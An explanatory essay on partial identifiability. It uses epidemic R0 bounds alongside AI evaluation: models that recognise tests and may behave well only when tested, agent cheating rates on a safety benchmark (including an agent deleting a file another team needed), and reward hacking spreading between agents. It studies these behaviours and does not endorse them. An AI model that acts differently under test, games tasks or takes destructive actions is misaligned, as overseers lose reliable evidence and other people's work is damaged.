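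Santos-Grueiro says that despite the theorem, tests can find violations, measure how robust a model is to known changes in its inputs, and filter out clearly incompetent systems. Good behaviour does not imply deception. The theorem applies only under its assumptions, so restricting the possible policies could restore identifiability. Observing the model's internal computations might also distinguish policies that produce the same responses.

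Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the two are equally common, the probability of any behaviour differs between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in natural units, that the model's observations give about whether it is in a test or real use. If the model's only clue is right 60 per cent of the time, I is about 0.02 and the limit is about 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaves exactly when the clue points to real use reaches this limit, misbehaving in 60 per cent of real cases and 40 per cent of tests. With a clue that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would misbehave in 95 per cent of real cases and 5 per cent of tests. Tests that are harder to recognise therefore provide better evidence about behaviour in real use.

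### How often models recognise tests

When asked directly, current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model did best, so the stronger models released since may do better still.

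Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly. The results also depend on the choice of real interactions, since all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use.

Models mention being tested much less often when nobody asks about it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of such remarks, but warns that models may recognise a test without saying so. In one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 showed clear recognition of the test in 5.1 per cent of runs and weak signs in another 53 per cent. In summaries of the reasoning, the figures were 2.6 and 29 per cent, so someone who read only the summaries would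 have missed about half of the signs.

Recognising a test matters for inferring a model's objectives only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models whose outputs stated that they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models' outputs stated that they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise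 the test.

If a model behaves well only in tests, the test results do not show how it behaves in real use. Case counts do not have this problem, because counting cases does not alter the virus. People may stay at home when they hear that cases are rising, but this changes the epidemic itself, and later counts record the change. A closer comparison is a contact survey whose participants avoid other people on the day they fill it in. Adding participants would not correct the error, but case counts could reveal it, because infections also depend on contacts on other days.

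## Conclusions that hold without full identification

Data can be enough to make a decision even when they leave a quantity undetermined. In the earlier outbreak where the observer saw only total cases, children might have caused most of the transmission or very little of it, but every matrix that fitted the data had an R0 of 1.77. Cutting everyone's transmission by 44 per cent (1 − 1/1.77) would therefore stop the growth whichever matrix was true. Halving transmission from children alone might not, because they might have caused very little of it.

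### When every candidate gives the same answer

Skalse and colleagues use the term "ambiguity tolerance" for how much ambiguity a use of the data can bear. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer to the user's question if R is true. The user can tolerate the ambiguity if, for any two reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This condition guarantees, before any data are collected, that the data will determine the answer. Once we have the data, it is enough for every candidate that fits them to give the same answer.

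The same data can be enough for one use but not for another. Suppose we know how someone ranks every possible journey to work. If journeys always go as planned, we can choose the best one for that person. But if a route might have a long delay, the ranking is not enough, because it doesn't show how large a risk of the worst journey the person would accept for a chance of the best.

When the candidates disagree, we can report the range of their answers. Researchers often add assumptions until only one answer is left, but then the precision comes from the assumptions. Skalse and colleagues instead follow the economists Charles Manski and Elie Tamer, who describe what remains possible under the assumptions we are willing to make.

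### Bounds on R0 from final sizes

Final sizes by age do not determine R0, but Britton (2001), in *Epidemics in heterogeneous communities*, shows that they give upper and lower bounds.

Suppose an outbreak infected vⱼ people in group j, which is a share zⱼ of the group. Write

rⱼ = −ln(1 − zⱼ)/zⱼ.

Multiplying the final-size equation by the size of the group turns it into

Σₖ Kⱼₖvₖ = rⱼvⱼ.

Suppose an outbreak starts with vⱼ cases in each group j, in a population so large that susceptible people never run out. By the equation, the next generation has rⱼvⱼ cases in group j, so every group grows by a factor between the smallest and largest r. Because K has no negative entries, extra cases in one generation can never reduce the number in the next, so the same limits apply to growth in every later generation. The growth factor per generation approaches R0, so R0 must also lie within these limits.

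If the outbreak infected 60 per cent of children and 30 per cent of adults, r is 1.53 for children and 1.19 for adults, so R0 is between 1.19 and 1.53, whatever the sizes of the two groups. As Britton explains in the 2022 lecture, R0 is at the upper bound if the most infected group caused all the infections, and at the lower bound if the least infected group did.

In a similar town that the infection has not yet reached, immunising a random share c of the population multiplies every entry of K by 1 − c, so the reproduction number becomes R0(1 − c). Immunising about 35 per cent (1 − 1/1.53) is enough to prevent a large outbreak, whoever infected whom in the first town. If R0 is 1.19, about 16 per cent is enough.

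The official can save doses by treating the groups differently. Immunising a share cⱼ of group j reduces rⱼ to (1 − cⱼ)rⱼ, so immunising 35 per cent of children and 16 per cent of adults is enough. If children are 30 per cent of the population, that is about 21 per cent of everyone. No smaller programme is certain to work, because either children or adults might have caused all the infections. In *Stochastic multitype epidemics in a community of households*, Ball, Britton and Lyne (2004) solve the harder version in which people also infect members of their own household. Finding the smallest safe allocation of vaccine is then a linear programming problem, and they apply the method to influenza outbreaks in Tecumseh, Michigan.

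Someone who knew only that 39 per cent of the population had been infected, and ignored age, would estimate an R0 of 1.27 and so immunise about 21 per cent of people at random. If R0 were actually 1.53, each case would still cause 1.2 others after this immunisation. The pooled final size gives no upper bound on R0, because it is consistent with nearly every child having been infected.

These bounds require that everyone was susceptible at the start, that transmission rates stayed constant, and that we know the true final sizes. The immunisation figures also assume a vaccine that protects completely. Some departures from these assumptions are easy to include. For example, if health authorities missed some child infections and the true share of children infected was between 60 and 80 per cent, the upper bound rises to 2.01 and the official should immunise 50 per cent at random.

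The assumption that people within each group are alike is harder to check. The 60 per cent infection rate among children could be the average of 90 per cent in crowded schools and 30 per cent in other schools with the same total number of children. In that case, R0 could be as high as 2.56, and a random programme would need to cover 61 per cent. Early growth offers a partial check. If it implied an R0 of 2, which is outside the original range, at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

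A larger outbreak lets us estimate the ends of the range more precisely, but it does not narrow the range. Britton's 2001 paper gives confidence regions for the upper end. The range widens as the final sizes in the two groups get further apart. If 90 per cent of children and 10 per cent of adults are infected, R0 is between 1.05 and 2.56. An official who immunised 61 per cent of the population to be safe might be immunising twelve times as many people as necessary.

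A fairly narrow range for R0 can also leave other questions open. In the original example, halving transmission from children would bring the reproduction number to between 0.76 and 1.19. The official can plan a vaccination programme using these final sizes, but cannot tell whether closing schools would bring the reproduction number below 1.

Immunity from infection is more common among people who are highly exposed or susceptible, so the herd immunity rule 1 − 1/R0 does not apply to it. In a model from Britton's lecture with six age groups and three levels of social activity, an outbreak with an R0 of 2.5 stops growing once 43 per cent of people are immune through infection, compared with 60 per cent through random vaccination. The lecture adds that this is not an argument for letting the infection spread.

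### The worst scenario behind an average score

We can find bounds for a benchmark score in a similar way. Suppose a group of test items makes up a share w of the total weight, and a model fails on a share p of all items. Even if every failure was in this group, the failure rate there can be at most

p/w,

or 100 per cent if p/w is larger than that. If the model failed on everything outside the group, the rate within it would be (p − (1 − w))/w, which is the lower bound when it is positive.

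The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a cheating rate for AI agents that shows how much this can matter. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, so each scenario has a weight of 4 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

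| | published cheating rate | highest possible rate in one scenario | fewest scenarios with any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 20% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 100% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 100% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 100% | 16 |

Claude Fable 5.2 might have cheated every time in one scenario and occasionally in another, or at a low rate in all of them. The difference between these patterns doesn't matter to a company whose work is spread evenly across the kinds of task in the test. It does matter to a company that wants an agent for one kind of task. A score of 0.8 per cent rules out a cheating rate above 20 per cent on that task in the test, but a score of 4.1 per cent is compatible with any rate.

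More detailed results would narrow these ranges. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and each of 11 environments, which gives more detail than one average but doesn't separate the 25 scenarios. If an agent cheated in 10 per cent of runs in an environment with two scenarios, the rates could be 10 per cent in both, or 20 per cent in one and zero in the other. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this makes it harder for a company to judge which scenario is most like its own work.

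Even the 20 per cent limit applies only to the runs Gray Swan observed. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times. An agent that cheats in 45 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of not cheating in any of five. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, the confidence interval is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. At the upper end, the agent could be cheating nearly every time in two scenarios.

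The graders may also miss some cheating. For this reason, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates in its own evaluations as lower bounds. If graders caught half the cheating, a reported 0.8 per cent would mean a true rate of 1.6 per cent, and the limit for one scenario would rise to 40 per cent.

A score gives no bound for conditions that the test leaves out, because w is then zero. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that tested its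 agents one at a time could therefore be badly wrong about how they would behave as a team.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

To draw any conclusions about an agent's behaviour in untested conditions, an observer needs assumptions about how the agent decides. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what follows from two strong assumptions. In the earlier results on inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knew how the environment worked but not what the agent wanted. Here the observer can measure what the agent wants (its utility, on a scale from 0 to 1) but doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning what it expects to happen.

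The first assumption, optimality, is that the agent always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. The second, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding, is that this model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. They suggest that grounding may be a reasonable assumption for an agent trained there by reinforcement learning. The observer also needs data on the results of every decision, so the agent must have tried them all.

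In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, old and new. Its objective is for as many patients as possible to recover. A hospital is considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. In training, 40 of every 100 patients already had healthy blood pressure. All 40 recovered with the new treatment, but only 20 with the old one.

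The AI's world model must match these figures. But the other 60 patients did not have healthy blood pressure in training, and they may differ from the first 40 in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness. The AI could predict that all or none of them will recover once they take the second drug.

| expected recoveries per 100 patients on the second drug | lowest possible | highest possible |
|---|---|---|
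| old treatment | 20 | 80 |
| new treatment | 40 | 100 |

The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match all the training data but lead to opposite choices. In one, the AI expects 80 recoveries with the new treatment and 20 with the old one. In the other, it expects 40 with the new treatment and 80 with the old one.

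The observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better even in the least favourable case. Suppose a share q of training cases already met the new condition, whatever the agent decided. Let m be the average utility of a decision in those cases. The observer can then rule out decision 2 in favour of decision 1 if

q m₁ > q m₂ + (1 − q).

The left side is calculated as if every other case turned out as badly as possible after decision 1, and the right side as if every other case turned out as well as possible after decision 2. The paper's theorem also covers decisions that affect the condition and agents that have information about the individual case. The paper also proves the converse, that if no alternative meets the condition, some world model that fits the data would lead the agent to choose decision 2.

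In the medical example, m is 1 for the new treatment and 0.5 for the old one, so q would have to be above two thirds, but it was only 0.4. Even if one treatment always worked in these cases and the other never did, q would still have to be above a half. Without further assumptions, behaviour in training therefore supports this kind of prediction only when the new condition was already common there.

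Training in several environments can narrow the ranges, because the agent's world model then has to be accurate in all of them. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will be different in the new hospital, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever happened in training.

They also show what happens when the assumptions are only roughly true. Under exact grounding, the AI expects the new treatment to produce between 40 fewer and 80 more recoveries per 100 patients than the old one. If its probabilities for the training environment may be wrong by up to 10 percentage points, the range is from 60 fewer to 90 more. (Bellot and colleagues give 55 and 88, but they searched by random sampling, which can miss the extremes.)

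When an AI's objective is in doubt, the most questionable assumption is that the observer can measure its utility. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of the cases where a patient recovers. The range is then from 64 fewer to 82 more, now counted in patients who are healthy by the AI's standard. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the range is from 100 fewer to 100 more, and the training data don't help predict the choice.

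For some questions, the range is too wide whatever the data are. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its decision is fair, meaning that it expects people in one group to do just as well as if they had belonged to another. If people in the first group have an average utility of 0.7, the AI may believe that belonging to the other group would change this by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero and always has a width of 1, so behaviour alone can never show that the AI believes it is treating people unfairly, or that it believes the treatment is almost fair.

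### Acting on a partly known reward function

A machine that acts for someone may have to make a choice even when several reward functions fit that person's behaviour. Many algorithms settle on one of these functions and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no good reason to trust an arbitrary pick, and that the user does not learn how much it could cost. They propose choosing the option x that minimises

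max L(R, x),

where L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x if R is the true reward function, and the maximum is over every R that fits.

The earlier action has two possible outcomes, whose rewards average 1 and each lie between 0 and 2. When outcome 2 is 90 per cent likely, the action is worth between 0.2 and 1.8 to the person, and the alternative is worth 0.5. The table shows how much a machine could lose compared with the best choice.

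| the machine's choice | largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| the alternative | 1.30 |
| the action | 0.30 |
| the action 81% of the time, otherwise the alternative | 0.24 |

An algorithm that happened to settle on rewards of 2 and 0 would choose the alternative and risk losing 1.30. The robust choice is the mixture in the last row. Lazzati and Metelli call its largest possible loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for this use. If outcome 2 were only 51 per cent likely, the action would be better under every reward function that fits the data, and the uninformativeness would be zero.

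Ambiguity tolerance gives only a yes or no. Lazzati and Metelli see this as a weakness because the loss may be small enough to accept when the candidates disagree slightly. They also point out that it can be hard to check whether all the candidates agree.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another for the person. The robust estimate is the midpoint of the range of possible values, so the error is at most half the width of the range. In the example, the action is between 0.3 worse and 1.3 better than the alternative, so the estimate is 0.5 better, with an error of at most 0.8.

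A robust estimate may not fit the data. In the outbreak where the observer saw only total cases, the number of child infections caused by one child case had to be between 0.23 and 0.41 or between 1.59 and 1.77. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1.00, which is off by at most 0.77. But no matrix that fits the totals has this value, so it is not the most likely one.

Planning for the worst case can also lower the average reward. If we thought every value of the action from 0.2 to 1.8 was equally likely, the action would be worth 1 on average. Always taking it would then be best, and the mixture would earn about 0.09 less on average. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they do not assume that anyone knows how likely each reward function is. They do assume limits on the size of the rewards. Without such limits, the possible loss in this example would be infinite whatever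 the machine did.

Whether a loss of 0.24 is acceptable depends on the stakes. If it is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more data where possible, and otherwise accepting a weaker guarantee. Here, watching the person choose at different odds would determine both rewards and reduce the possible loss to zero. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing more behaviour does not help without knowledge of how the person's rewards lead to choices.
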